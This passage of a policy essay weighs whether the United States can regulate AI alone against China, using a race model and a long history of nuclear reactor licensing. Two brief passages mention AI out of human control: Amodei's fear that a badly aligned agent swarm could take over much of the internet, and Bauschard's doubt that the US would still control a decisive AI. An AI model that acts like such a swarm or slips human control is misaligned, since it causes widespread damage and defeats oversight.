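The model has no regulator, but adding one shows when regulating alone loses. Suppose e is 1 and there are three teams: an American leader, a second American company 0.1 behind it and a Chinese company 0.4 behind it. Without rules, the leader chooses a safety of only 0.1 because of its American rival, and the risk of disaster is 90 per cent. Now suppose an American law requires both American companies to choose at least 0.4. The second company can no longer catch up by choosing less safety than the leader, and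 the Chinese company would have to drop to zero safety to draw level, which would gain it nothing. The leader still wins, and the risk falls to 60 per cent.

If the law requires 0.6, the Chinese company can win with a safety level just under 0.2. The United States then loses the race, and the risk is about 80 per cent, higher than under the weaker law. So in this model a country can regulate alone up to the size of its lead over foreign rivals. A stricter law would reduce safety and lose it the race. With e at 0.5, the Chinese company would compete only if the American requirement exceeded 0.8. An agreement binding all three companies could set any safety level.

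How far this result applies to the real race depends on the model's assumptions. In the model, skill is fixed, so nobody learns from a rival and there is no follower effect. Every gain in safety reduces speed by an equal amount, although in reality some safety work also makes models more useful. Only the winner can cause a disaster, although in reality a company in third place could too. There is also a single race with a single prize, so coming second by a day is as bad as coming second by a decade. Trump makes the same assumption when he says that "whoever wins AI wins". The first two assumptions may overstate the disadvantage of regulating alone.

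### Spending the lead on safety

In February 2025, Amodei made the same argument less formally in an interview with the newsletter ChinaTalk. He called the common objection to AI laws, that China would jump ahead if the United States slowed itself down, "absolutely correct". He worried that if the two countries were level, neither would have any room for caution, just as a leader with no gap chooses no safety in the model by Armstrong and colleagues. He proposed widening the American lead with export controls on chips. If the United States were two years ahead, he said, it might use six months of that to make its own systems safe and still be in front. He added that the plan might prove futile.

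Amodei expected laws to work within a country because they can bind every competitor. American companies compete hard, but under one law each knows the others are following it. He saw no authority that could bind the United States and China in the same way, and thought only very strong evidence of danger could persuade both governments to hold back.

The plan works only if the United States has a large enough lead to give some of it up. In 2023 Navigating AI Risks, a newsletter, judged the American lead large enough to allow for guardrails even if they stifled innovation. Sacks estimates the lead at six to nine months. Giving up six of those months would leave the United States level with China or barely ahead, the position Amodei most wanted to avoid.

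But a month of delay may now improve safety more than it used to. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that slowing down made little sense in 2023, because the models of that time could not act on their own or deceive anyone in a sophisticated way, so researchers would have had little to study. With today's models, they can study in detail how such systems go wrong. If he is right, the United States did well to save its lead until now. However, his claim that a year or two of slower development would be enough rests only on his own judgement. Lifland doubts it, and thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead could cover.

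Lifland reaches the opposite conclusion from Bessent. He thinks the United States should pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, American developers would resume and go as slowly as they could without losing. An early pause is a gamble on how China responds, because an eight-month lead allows at most eight months of waiting. It would be less risky if the follower effect is strong, since Chinese progress would also slow during the pause.

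### What safety rules cost

In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a late 2025 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander estimated that many safety rules would use up very little of America's lead over China. He first considered disclosure and testing laws such as California's SB 53. He put the annual budgets of two non-profits, METR and Apollo Research, at about $5 million and $15 million, and so allowed $25 million for a company to do similar work. Training a next-generation model would probably cost $25 billion to $75 billion, so testing would add at most about 0.1 per cent. People at AI companies told him that staff time, complexity and delay raised the true figure to about 1 per cent. He added another 1 per cent for the rules that safety advocates would probably ask for next, such as outside audits and chips that report their location.

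Alexander put the American advantage in compute at ten to one. Rules that raised the cost of training by 2 per cent would reduce it to about 9.8 to one. He also estimated that a tenfold advantage was worth one to two years, so a 2 per cent loss comes to between three and six days. Even if he is wrong by a factor of five and the rules raise the cost by 10 per cent, the loss is roughly two to four weeks.

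Alexander's cost estimate is a good answer to the claim that any binding rule would hand China the lead. It has little bearing on licensing, though, because it covers rules under which a company pays for tests and carries on. A company that must wait for permission to train loses time that it can't recover by spending more. Readers of Astral Codex Ten raised similar objections. One pointed out that some safety advocates want to limit each training run to the amount of compute used for the last generation of models, which would hold companies back more with every new data centre. Another thought that tracking chips would mean redesigning how companies sell them and run data centres, which would cost far more than 1 per cent. Alexander accepts that much heavier rules could one day matter, especially if China solves its chip shortage.

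Alexander also thinks some safety rules might increase the American lead. SB 53 requires large developers to disclose how they protect unreleased models from theft, and the location checks he priced would make it harder to smuggle American chips into China. In the lead arithmetic, a rule that slowed American developers by 2 per cent and Chinese ones by 3 per cent would increase the lead. Alexander doesn't estimate how much these rules would slow China, so a larger lead is only a possibility. He expects more damage from laws such as Colorado's 2024 act on discrimination by AI, because they burden the schools, hospitals and small businesses that use AI. China hopes to win through wide use of AI, where he thinks the United States is weaker.

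### Harms at home

The arguments so far treat safety rules as slowing AI development. Sunstein (2026), in *AI Regulation and the China Question*, focuses on the rules' purpose. A clean air law protects Americans from power station smoke whatever China does, so they shouldn't have to put up with the smoke until China passes a similar law. Courts can already hold AI companies liable for libel or fraud, and it would be strange to suspend that liability until Chinese courts imposed it too. He thinks the merits of an AI commission that extended such protections, for instance to property or cybersecurity, would have little to do with China.

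He makes a similar case about greenhouse gases, which do cross borders. American cuts reduce the harm to Americans somewhat even if no other country acts, and he thinks acting first has probably encouraged others to follow. But one country's rules on AI may protect its people less than its rules on smoke do. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a badly aligned swarm of agents could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. An American law might stop an American company from accidentally releasing such a swarm, but it would not stop a Chinese company from doing so eight months later. The delay would still give people time to prepare defences.

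Sunstein supports a commission on three conditions: it must deal with serious domestic risks, it must not stifle desirable innovation, and its rules must not endanger American interests. He gives the example of a rule meant to prevent AI cyberattacks that also holds back AI used to defend against them. These conditions make China relevant again, because someone who believes that slowing frontier AI development would endanger the country can accept everything Sunstein writes about smoke and fraud and still reject licensing frontier models. Matt Reardon, a reader, made much the same point in reply. He wrote that the dispute is less about whether any sensible AI rule exists than about rules strong enough to make people feel secure against existential risks, and that those rules affect the very work in which the winner might take everything.

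### If a short lead is decisive

Reardon's point leads to the best argument against regulating alone, which is that even a short time in front might give an adversary a permanent advantage. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, American policy under Biden stemmed partly from the belief that the first country to build human-level AI would gain irreversible dominance. Amodei went further in his early 2025 essay on the Chinese company DeepSeek, quoted in ArnoldIT's *A Case for Export Controls in the Wake of Deepseek Kerfuffle* (2025). He argued that China could pull ahead even from a tie, because it could direct more talent and money to military uses and already has a large industrial base. It might then take "a commanding lead on the global stage, not just for AI but for everything".

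A few months would matter so much because AI would be doing research. A reader of Astral Codex Ten argued that the country whose AI does the best research could get ahead in every technology at once, and that a country the equivalent of decades ahead would dominate the others much as European powers did in the nineteenth century. On this view, a regulator couldn't correct its mistake later, because the rival would already be out of reach by the time anyone noticed that the lead was gone.

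Even so, if the race has a finish, the leader can slow down somewhat and still win. Suppose the United States is T months of work away from the decisive level of AI and China is T + 8 months away. If rules slow American developers by a share s and China keeps its pace, the United States arrives after T/(1 − s) months, so it still arrives first if s is below 8/(T + 8). That limit is 25 per cent if the finish is two years away for the United States and 40 per cent if it is one year away. People who expect the decisive moment soon therefore have less reason to fear a given percentage slowdown than people who expect it late, because the slowdown has less time to reduce the lead. But arriving only a day early would be of little use. If the winner needs to be four months ahead to use its advantage, the limit for a two-year race drops from 25 to about 14 per cent. Nobody knows T or the size of the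 lead, so a cautious government would stay well below the limit.

Critics doubt that a short lead would be decisive. In Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, Alexander points out that being first with electricity gave no country lasting dominance, and that all developed countries soon had it. He limits this argument to AI as a normal technology on the scale of electricity, and people who fear a decisive lead think it is much more than that. An article in Lawfare observes that AI products have few network effects, the advantages of having many users, which can lock in whoever was first. It concludes that American superiority is useful at the margin but does not justify abandoning the usual cost-benefit analysis. That is convincing about markets but less so about weapons, where an advantage might need to last only long enough for one side to use it.

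Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks how a slightly better model would lead to military domination, given that factories, energy, logistics and allies also decide wars. He then asks why anyone should assume that the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to make all of those irrelevant. The second question is harder for supporters of the race, because the more decisive they believe AI to be, the more they should fear losing control of it as well as losing the race.

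Whether strict rules are worth having then depends on e, the enmity in the race model. Suppose they would cut the risk of an AI disaster caused by any country from 10 to 5 per cent, but raise the chance that China wins from 20 to 35 per cent. Because the increase in the chance of a Chinese victory is three times the reduction in the risk of disaster, the rules are worth having only if a Chinese victory would be less than a third as bad as a disaster.

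## What stopped reactor building in the United States

Nobody started building a power reactor in the United States between 1977 and 2013, according to the World Nuclear Association's *United States of America*. Scholl and Andreessen blame the NRC for this gap, and premise 1 of the argument depends on that claim. The country still has 94 reactors, more than any other, and they supply about a fifth of its electricity. But utilities ordered all except the newest two before 1974.

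### Orders and cancellations

*Prospects for Nuclear Power* (Davis 2011) counts 54 reactors operating in 1974 and another 197 on order. The Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, predicted that reactors would produce half of American electricity by the end of the century. But utilities finished fewer than half of the reactors on order in 1974. According to *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause*, a 2011 blog post by the energy researchers Koomey and Hultman, utilities placed their last order of the period in 1978 and cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973.

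The NRC opened in January 1975 with the old commission's staff and rules, just after the market for electricity had changed. Both facts weaken Andreessen's claim that its creation put an end to new plants, though the timing seems to fit. Demand for electricity had grown by about 7 per cent a year since around 1960, but the oil shocks of 1973 and 1979 cut that to about 3 per cent. A utility that ordered a reactor in 1973, to be ready ten years later, would have expected demand to nearly double in the meantime. At 3 per cent a year, demand rises by only a third in ten years.

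Utilities therefore had more power stations than they needed. They usually aim for 15 to 20 per cent more capacity than peak demand requires. By 1975 they had 35 per cent more, and the surplus was still above 30 per cent in most years up to 1984. Borrowing also became expensive. The interest rate that banks charge their best customers reached about 20 per cent in 1980 and 1981. Inflation forced utilities to ask state commissions for higher prices, some for the first time in 25 years, and the commissions began to question what the utilities were spending on reactors.

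On 28 March 1979 a valve failed at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The operators misread what was happening and turned off a vital safety system, and part of the reactor's core melted. Nobody was injured, but the NRC stopped issuing licences for a time and wrote hundreds of new requirements, many of which applied to plants already under construction.

The Three Mile Island accident can't be the whole explanation for the collapse. Hultman and Koomey (2013) found that 40 per cent of all American reactor cancellations between 1960 and 2010 came before it. This is weaker evidence against blaming regulation in general, because the rules had been getting stricter since the late 1960s. Some of the early cancellations may have been a response to costs that those rules had already raised.

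A change in who paid for cost overruns also discouraged new orders. Peter Bradford, a former NRC commissioner, blames a 1978 law that opened electricity generation to independent companies. Before then, utilities could pass overruns on to their customers, who had no other supplier. In a competitive market, investors bore that risk, and Bradford says they have avoided new reactors in every country with such a market. If he is right, orders would have stayed low even if the NRC had relaxed its rules in 1980.

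### Why reactors became so expensive

Most researchers compare reactors by overnight cost, which excludes interest during construction, as if the plant were built overnight. This makes it easier to compare plants from periods with different interest rates, but it leaves out much of the cost of delay. Davis reports that reactors ordered in the 1950s took about five years to build on average, and those ordered in the 1970s took about 14.

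A simple calculation shows how delay and interest rates combine. Suppose a company borrows the whole cost of a reactor and spends the money evenly over the construction period. Interest then adds the following to the overnight cost:

| Interest rate | Built in 5 years | Built in 14 years |
|---|---|---|
| 5 per cent | 13 per cent | 43 per cent |
| 10 per cent | 28 per cent | 110 per cent |

The longer construction time alone adds 30 percentage points, and the higher interest rate alone adds 15. Together they add 97, which leaves 52 points that neither would have caused without the other. If safety rules caused the delay and the Federal Reserve caused the high interest rates, nobody can say what share of those 52 points is due to the safety rules. This is one reason estimates of the cost of regulation differ so much.

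Koomey and Hultman (2007), in *A reactor-level analysis of busbar costs for US nuclear plants, 1970-2005*, calculated the full cost, including interest, of the electricity that each of 99 American reactors produced. Some forecasts for the next generation of plants were far below what these reactors had typically cost. Koomey and Hultman did not try to divide the cost among its causes, but the comparison suggests that the industry habitually promised lower costs than it could deliver, which would have hurt it under any regulator.

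*Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016) has the largest collection of data, with overnight costs for 349 reactors in seven countries, or 58 per cent of all reactors ever built. The median cost of American reactors under construction at the time of the Three Mile Island accident and finished later was 2.8 times that of earlier ones, and they took 2.2 times as long to build. Costs rose much less in several other countries and fell in some periods. Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus concluded that nuclear technology has no built-in tendency to become more expensive, which would mean that something particular to the United States went wrong.

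Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016), in *A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"*, disputed both the data and the conclusion. They objected that overnight costs exclude interest, and that the French figures also omit €10 billion of engineering, labour and start-up costs. They said South Korea was the only country in the data where costs fell in the modern era, and that its figures came from the Korean utility without an independent audit. They also objected that outsiders could not check the data. The Breakthrough Institute, the think tank where Lovering and Nordhaus worked, now offers the data for download with its summary, *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors*.

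These objections weaken the international comparison more than the American result. Koomey and colleagues agree that the accident raised American costs, partly through new rules, and adding interest would make the increase even larger. But while those reactors were under construction, interest rates also reached record highs and there was a glut of generating capacity. Some utilities slowed the work because they no longer needed the power so soon. The figure of 2.8 therefore reflects everything that affected those plants' costs, and the new rules account for an unknown share.

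Costs had also begun to rise before the accident. Lang (2017), in *Nuclear power learning and deployment rates*, examined seven countries and found that costs stopped falling and began to rise in the late 1960s and 1970s. He considers the benefits lost since then substantial. It is hard to blame the NRC alone, because the rise began before the commission existed and also affected countries it never regulated.

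### Dividing up the increase

*Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) went further than the earlier studies in tracing the increase to particular causes. It started with the overnight costs of 107 American plants and found that cost per unit of capacity more than doubled each time the country's total nuclear capacity doubled. For three of the four most widely built American designs, the first plant was the cheapest, although engineers usually expect a design to become cheaper with repetition.

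Eash-Gates and colleagues studied the cost of a standard Westinghouse plant from 1976 to 1987, using Department of Energy records that divide it into 61 accounts. Indirect costs, such as engineering design, supervision and temporary buildings, made up 72 per cent of the increase in cost. In 1988, the compilers of the records attributed the increase to new safety rules, the way companies reacted to them, repeated redesign and rework, and managers who were preoccupied with inspectors. They also blamed low morale among workers, which they thought all the other problems had caused.

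That list mixes regulation with poor management. Suppose the NRC issues a new fire-protection rule after a builder has installed the cables in a control room. The engineers have to redraw the plans, and the crew has to remove and replace some of the cables. Other crews wait for the room or work elsewhere out of order. The rule caused these problems, but a well-run company would spend less dealing with them than a badly run one. Companies had also made themselves vulnerable by starting construction with as little as 10 per cent of the design complete, according to Koomey and Hultman.

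Eash-Gates and colleagues then studied the containment building, the steel and concrete shell that keeps radioactive material from escaping in an accident. They modelled its cost from material quantities, prices, wages and how fast workers installed the material, and assigned each change between 1976 and 2017 to a cause. About 30 per cent of the cost increase came from regulators and other safety staff interrupting work on the site. Another 30 per cent or so came from research and redesign, and the remaining 40 per cent or so from a decline in workers' performance that no rule had directly required.

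The first of these figures refers to the increase in the direct cost of one building, not to the share of reactor costs caused by regulation. That building accounted for only 3 to 4 per cent of the cost of a plant in 1976 and 1987. The figure also probably underestimates regulation's effect on the building's cost. The redesign, which made the steel shell five times as thick, was partly meant to let air cool the reactor in an emergency without help from operators. Eash-Gates and colleagues acknowledge that safety rules may also have indirectly caused some of the decline in performance.

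Regulation and poor management both appear to have made reactor construction less productive. Between 1976 and 1987, the amount of steel installed per worker-hour fell by 40 per cent and the amount of concrete by half, a much faster decline than in the rest of the construction industry. The sharpest drop came between 1979 and 1980, which suggests that the rules written after Three Mile Island had a large effect. But interviews with workers at the time indicated that they were unproductive for 75 per cent of their scheduled hours. The main causes were missing materials or tools, overcrowded work areas and clashes between crews' schedules, most of which a manager can fix without permission from the NRC.

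### The case against the regulator

Ted Nordhaus, who co-wrote the seven-country study, puts most of the blame on regulation in the Breakthrough Institute's *It's the Regulation, Stupid*. He argues that American reactor costs jumped twice, each time after a major change in the rules. The first jump came after a federal court ruled in the Calvert Cliffs case of 1971 that the Atomic Energy Commission had to apply a new environmental law in full when it licensed reactors. Licensing stopped for two years while the commission rewrote its rules to withstand further lawsuits. Reactors finished under the new rules took over two years longer to build and cost about 25 per cent more. The second jump came after Three Mile Island.

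Nordhaus thinks most of the cost comes from the plants themselves rather than the paperwork, because plants have become larger and more complicated as regulators have tried to remove ever smaller risks. His example is the EPR, a French design with two containment structures and four independent backup cooling systems, which needs about twice as much steel and cement per unit of capacity as any earlier commercial reactor. A company can't recover that cost by managing construction well. He also argues that the extra protection brought little benefit, because the accident at Three Mile Island, which had none of the later safety systems, had no detectable effect on public health.

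The NRC's power to order changes to a half-built plant may have been the most damaging part of the system. The second part of AEI's *Can America Build Nuclear Again* argues that this power drove up costs more than any other regulatory instrument after Three Mile Island. A company that knows all the rules in advance can decide whether a reactor is worth building. If the rules change after it has spent $2 billion, it must either pay for the changes or lose that money. Construction times were consistent with this. The first part of the analysis reports that plants completed in the 1960s took 40 to 60 months to build, while by the late 1970s the same types routinely needed 150 to 200.

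Even so, costs varied widely among plants that faced the same regulator. The St. Lucie 2 reactor in Florida was under construction when the accident happened, yet its builders finished it in six years at an overnight cost of $3,100 per kilowatt in 2010 dollars, which the Breakthrough Institute describes as relatively competitive. The most expensive plants of that period cost nearly $11,000 per kilowatt. St. Lucie 2 doesn't prove that every utility could have done the same, but it does show that the NRC's rules alone didn't make reactors unaffordable and that much depended on the builder.

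Courts, states and contractors share some of the blame that falls on the NRC. The delay after Calvert Cliffs resulted from a lawsuit under a federal environmental law. The Shoreham plant on Long Island was complete and had a full-power licence from the NRC in April 1989, but the state's governor and the plant's owner closed it that year because they doubted that people nearby could escape in an emergency. At Olkiluoto in Finland, inspectors held up construction after finding that the concrete in a foundation was too porous, a delay that could be attributed to either regulation or bad concrete.

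The damage done by changing the rules during construction matters more for AI than the exact share of reactor costs that regulation caused. That damage suggests that licensing does the most harm when companies must commit money before they know what the regulator will require. The scheme in *Certified Safe* could create this problem, because developers would learn the requirements for release only during training. A scheme that fixed its requirements before training began would avoid the problem, but might test for the wrong dangers.

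### The dispute over ALARA

Critics compare ALARA, the rule that radiation doses be kept "as low as reasonably achievable," to a ratchet. The rule rests on the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that cancer risk rises in proportion to dose, so no dose is completely safe. Under that assumption, there is always some risk left to remove, and what counts as reasonable depends partly on what a plant can afford. Whenever engineers find a cheaper way to build reactors, a regulator could decide that owners can afford more protection. Safety spending would then absorb the savings, and nuclear power would never become much cheaper than its competitors.

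The figures for Three Mile Island show what is at stake in the model. Nordhaus cites an NRC estimate that about 2 million people living within 50 miles received an average dose of 2 millirem, or 0.00002 sieverts, about a sixth of the dose from a chest X-ray. With a commonly used risk of death from cancer of 5 per cent per sievert, the linear model gives

2,000,000 × 0.00002 × 0.05 = 2 deaths.

Several hundred thousand people in a population of that size will die of cancer anyway, so no study could detect two more deaths. A critic who believes such small doses are harmless would say the true number is zero. A defender would say two is the best available estimate, and that a regulator shouldn't ignore deaths just because they are too few to show up in statistics.

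Khlaaf, who wrote the Time article on regulating AI, defended both the model and the rule in a November 2025 report with Sofia Guerra, another safety engineer. They wrote it for the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI. They accept that the evidence of harm from doses below 100 millisieverts is weak or inconclusive, but point out that the rival models, in which small doses are harmless or even beneficial, also lack good human data. International bodies, including the United Nations committee on radiation, have weighed the alternatives over several decades and kept the linear model as the default. Guerra and Khlaaf object that the critics select studies that suggest a low risk and ignore others that suggest a higher one.

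They also think critics misunderstand ALARA. Under the rule, a plant's operator must compare the benefit of each reduction in dose with its cost, and may stop when a further reduction would be too expensive. Suppose the regulator values preventing one person-sievert of exposure (for example, 0.01 sieverts for each of 100 workers) at $500,000. The operator would have to install a $300,000 shield that prevented one person-sievert over its lifetime, but could refuse a $1 million shield that did the same. A fixed price like this stops the ratchet, whether or not the linear model is correct.

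Guerra and Khlaaf concede that some plants and regulators may reduce doses for the sake of it, or be more cautious than necessary to secure approval. They would correct these practices but keep ALARA. That is a reasonable reply to the claim that ALARA is irrational, but it doesn't show how much money the excess caution has cost. Eash-Gates and colleagues do not separate ALARA from other safety rules, so their results don't show this either. Many of the expensive features that Nordhaus complains about, such as extra cooling systems, are there to prevent accidents, and repealing ALARA would not remove them.

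The two sides also draw opposite lessons from the industry's safety record. Nordhaus thinks it shows that nuclear power was already very safe before regulators added the later rules. Guerra and Khlaaf credit the rules, and note that the accident at Three Mile Island showed the value of a tight containment building. Both could be right about different rules. The containment building was in place before the accident and worked, but its success is little help in judging whether the hundreds of requirements added afterwards were worth their cost.

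### Fourteen licences and two new reactors

The NRC did not block all new plants. In September 2007 it received the first application for a new reactor in almost three decades. At the time, gas prices were close to a record high, Congress had approved new subsidies for nuclear power, and many people expected a limit on carbon emissions. By the end of 2011 companies had applied for combined licences to build and operate 28 reactors, according to the EIA, the government's energy statistics agency. The NRC later licensed 14 of them at eight sites.

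The NRC's *Combined License Holders for New Reactors* and the trade association NEI's *New Nuclear Plant Status* give most of the dates from which the length of each review can be worked out:

| Plant | Reactors | Applied | Licensed | Review (years) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vogtle, Georgia | 2 | March 2008 | February 2012 | 3.9 | Both running |
| V.C. Summer, South Carolina | 2 | March 2008 | March 2012 | 4.0 | Abandoned during construction |
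| Fermi, Michigan | 1 | September 2008 | May 2015 | 6.6 | Not built |
| South Texas Project | 2 | September 2007 | February 2016 | 8.4 | Not built, licences ended in 2018 |
| Levy County, Florida | 2 | July 2008 | October 2016 | 8.2 | Not built, licences ended in 2018 |
| William States Lee, South Carolina | 2 | December 2007 | December 2016 | 9.0 | Not built |
| North Anna, Virginia | 1 | November 2007 | June 2017 | 9.5 | Not built |
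| Turkey Point, Florida | 2 | June 2009 | April 2018 | 8.8 | Not built |

Companies began building four of the 14 reactors they had permission for and finished two. The licences that ended in 2018 ended at the owners' request. Companies withdrew or suspended most of the other applications. The NRC does sometimes refuse applications, and its records show that in 2022 it denied one from Oklo, a start-up that wanted to build a small, unconventional reactor.

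Andreessen's claim that the NRC's existence guarantees that no new plants will be built is therefore false for this period. Companies gave up mainly because the price of gas fell sharply in 2009, as drilling companies learned to extract it from shale. Plans in Congress to limit carbon emissions stalled at about the same time. Davis reports that the chairman of one large nuclear company said he wouldn't start a new plant until the price of gas more than doubled and companies had to pay $25 a ton for carbon emissions. Cheap gas also hurt reactors that owners had paid for long before. Of the 13 that closed between 2013 and 2022, seven could not compete in their local electricity markets, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Energy* (2026).

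Even a quick review would have come too late for most of the eight sites, although critics of the NRC can argue that its reviews, which averaged 7.3 years, took so long that the opportunity had passed before most companies had permission to build. If the NRC had decided on the South Texas application within 18 months, the company would have had its licence in March 2009, when gas was already becoming cheaper and the country was in recession. Applicants' loss of interest may also have lengthened the later reviews, since a company with no plans to build has little reason to answer the NRC's questions quickly.

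The unused licences are evidence against the claim that the NRC refused to approve reactors, but they are much weaker evidence against the claim that its rules made reactors unaffordable. An approved reactor still has to have the thick walls, backup systems and inspections that the NRC requires. If those requirements made nuclear power too expensive, companies would get their licences and then not build, which is what happened.

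Even a moderate effect of regulation on cost could have determined whether reactors were built. For plants that open in 2031, the government's forecasters expect electricity from a new reactor to cost 8.8 cents per kilowatt-hour after tax credits, compared with 7.7 cents from an efficient new gas plant. If unnecessary rules account for that difference, an eighth of the reactor's cost, removing them would make the two cost the same. New wind and solar plants would still be cheaper, at under 6 cents, although they don't produce power all the time.

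### Vogtle and V.C. Summer

The NRC approved the two projects that went ahead, but costs at Vogtle still rose. Southern Company's subsidiary Georgia Power originally expected the two new reactors there to cost $14 billion. Eash-Gates and colleagues report that by 2020 the estimate had reached $25 billion, or $11,000 per kilowatt, and was still rising. The reactors started commercial operation in July 2023 and April 2024. The licence review had taken less than four years, but another 11 years passed before the first reactor sold any power.

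In South Carolina, the owners of V.C. Summer abandoned two reactors of the same design in July 2017 after spending $9 billion on them. Their customers got no electricity from either. Workers at the two sites installed steel three to four times more slowly than the industry's cost guidelines assume, and concrete eight to thirteen times more slowly. The builders had tried to save time with factory-made sections, but these still needed welding, wiring and quality checks on site, and many workers lacked training.

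Combined licences were supposed to prevent a repeat of the 1980s by settling the design before construction began, but both plants still had large overruns. Nobody had finished a reactor from scratch in the United States for many years, and Davis writes that by 2011 engineering and construction companies had lost much of their relevant experience. Regulation may be partly responsible for that loss if it helped cause the long gap, but relaxing the rules in 2012 wouldn't have brought back the workers who knew how to build a reactor.

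### Faster approvals since 2024

Congress and the White House have since accepted part of the case against the NRC. The ADVANCE Act of July 2024 required the commission to license reactors more efficiently and capped some of the fees applicants pay. Trump's order of May 2025 went further by imposing the 18-month limit and directing the NRC to reconsider ALARA and the linear no-threshold model. A separate order that day set a goal of having ten large reactors under construction by 2030, and justified faster building partly by "a global race to dominate in artificial intelligence". Guerra and Khlaaf object that the government is using fear of losing that race to weaken nuclear safety rules. They also warn that a fixed deadline could pressure the NRC to approve designs with no safety record.

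In March 2026 the NRC adopted a new set of rules for advanced reactors, which companies can use instead of the existing ones. It has also approved several projects:

- TerraPower received a construction permit for a 345-megawatt reactor in Wyoming on 4 March 2026. It had applied in March 2024, so the review took just under two years.
- The Tennessee Valley Authority received one for a 300-megawatt reactor at Oak Ridge on 29 September 2026. It had applied in May 2025, a little over 16 months earlier.
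- Long Mott Energy applied at the end of March 2025 for a permit to build X-energy's reactors in Texas. The Congressional Research Service still listed no approval in late October 2026, almost 19 months later.

These reviews are much shorter than the 7.3-year average for combined licences, but they cover less, because each company still needs an operating licence. The two permits also show that the NRC can work faster without a change in the legal standard for safety, which supports the complaint that the earlier reviews took longer than necessary.

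The Department of Energy's test reactors are better evidence for the NRC's critics. In August 2025 the department announced that it would authorise test reactors under its own legal powers, without NRC licences, and by 4 July 2026 four of them had achieved a sustained chain reaction. No company could have obtained a combined licence and built a reactor in that time under the old system. But test reactors do not have to sell electricity at a competitive price, and most of the licensed projects failed because they could not. NuScale, which designs small reactors, had the same problem in Idaho, where it and its customer cancelled their project in November 2023 because local power companies would not commit to buying enough of the electricity.

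If American companies start building large reactors again, it will be difficult to tell how much the faster approvals contributed. Data centres have pushed up demand for electricity for the first time in many years. In June 2026 the government offered $17.5 billion in conditional loans for reactor parts, and in September it announced an agreement with South Korea to pursue $120 billion of investment in eight large reactors. Demand and cheap finance were both missing when utilities cancelled their orders in the 1970s and 1980s. Even so, six of the reactors that the NRC licensed between 2015 and 2018 still have valid licences, and as of October 2026 their owners had announced no plans to build them.

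## How China came to lead in building reactors

China approved 49 reactors from January 2022 through July 2026 (Lin, *China Approves Eight New Nuclear Reactors Worth USD24 Billion*, 2026). In 2026 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) issued construction permits for at least three plants, none with a large reactor. The X-energy project in Texas received one of these permits on 9 November, a little over 19 months after it applied (Patel, *Landmark NRC Construction Permit Ushers in Next Phase for Dow’s Xe-100 HTGR*, 2026).

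American companies stopped building reactors, but Scholl is right that American regulation caused this gap only if China also gained something from their absence.

### Where China is ahead

The United States still has a larger fleet than China, with 94 reactors and about 97 gigawatts (GW) of capacity, according to Energy Collective's *The future of nuclear energy in the US and worldwide* (2026). A large reactor produces roughly one gigawatt. China had 59 reactors at the end of 2025, third behind the United States and France. That count comes from a government report covered in *中国核电工程建设规模稳居世界第一* (2026), an article in the state newspaper Science and Technology Daily (科技日报).

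| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Reactors running | 94 (97 GW) | 59 (62 GW) |
| Share of electricity | 19 per cent | 4.6 per cent |
| Reactors under construction, mid-2026 | No large ones | 37 |
| Time to build | About 11 years at Vogtle | 5 to 6 years |
| Overnight cost per kilowatt | About $15,000 at Vogtle | $1,800 to $2,500 |

The overnight costs come from Liu's Harvard University seminar, *Breaking the Cost Escalation Curse on Nuclear Power*. Exchange rates and inflation make comparisons between countries rough, but a gap of six to eight times is too large for either to explain. The eight reactors that China's cabinet, the State Council, approved on 31 July should also be cheap, at about $3 billion each. If their average size is 1.19 GW, the average for reactors China has approved but not finished, that is about $2,500 per kilowatt.

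China's fleet may overtake the American one around 2030. The current five-year plan sets a target of 110 GW by then, though China missed its previous target of 70 GW, reaching 62 GW at the end of 2025.

Russia leads in reactor exports. In mid-2026 it was building 22 reactors abroad, while all other exporters together were building four (Green, *Nuclear power's quarter-century of stagnation has no end in sight*, 2026). Green campaigns against nuclear power, but his figures come from the annual World Nuclear Industry Status Report. China has exported power reactors only to Pakistan. American companies still win some foreign work. In September, Westinghouse and the construction company Bechtel agreed on the main terms for Poland's first nuclear plant (Proctor, *Bechtel-Westinghouse Group, PEJ Agree on Terms for Poland's First Nuclear Power Plant*, 2026).

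It is harder to tell which country leads in inventing reactors. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, judged in 2024 that China was 10 to 15 years ahead in deploying the newest types of reactor. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *State-Driven Nuclear Expansion is Winning Energy Race*, the think tank attributed this lead more to China building promising designs than to inventing them. China already runs a gas-cooled reactor at Shidaowan, while the Texas project has only just received permission to build one. An analyst quoted in Wu (2026), *Driven by AI demand, China on track to pass US*, says the United States still has an edge in fusion research.

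### Why China could build so many

State-owned companies build and run China's reactors, and Liu found that they borrow at 3 to 4 per cent. If a company spends evenly over five and a half years of construction and borrows at 3.5 per cent, interest adds about 10 per cent to the overnight cost. At 8 per cent over 11 years, it would add 57 per cent. Cheap loans therefore make Chinese reactors much easier to afford, but they can't explain the gap in overnight costs, which exclude interest.

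The builders also know they can sell the power. In 2013 the government set a price of 0.43 yuan (7 cents) per kilowatt-hour for all new reactors, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in China*. Many people thought the price too low to be profitable, but it was predictable. Demand was growing fast enough to cause shortages. China's coal lies mostly in the north and north-west, far from the coastal cities, and burning it had caused severe smog.

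American demand was roughly flat for two decades, as Saunders and Poneman noted in *Can America Build Enough Nuclear Reactors?* (2026). This makes a large difference to how many reactors a country can use. Ten reactors of average size, running for as many hours as Chinese ones did in 2025, generate

10 × 1.19 million kilowatts × 7,800 hours = 93 billion kilowatt-hours a year.

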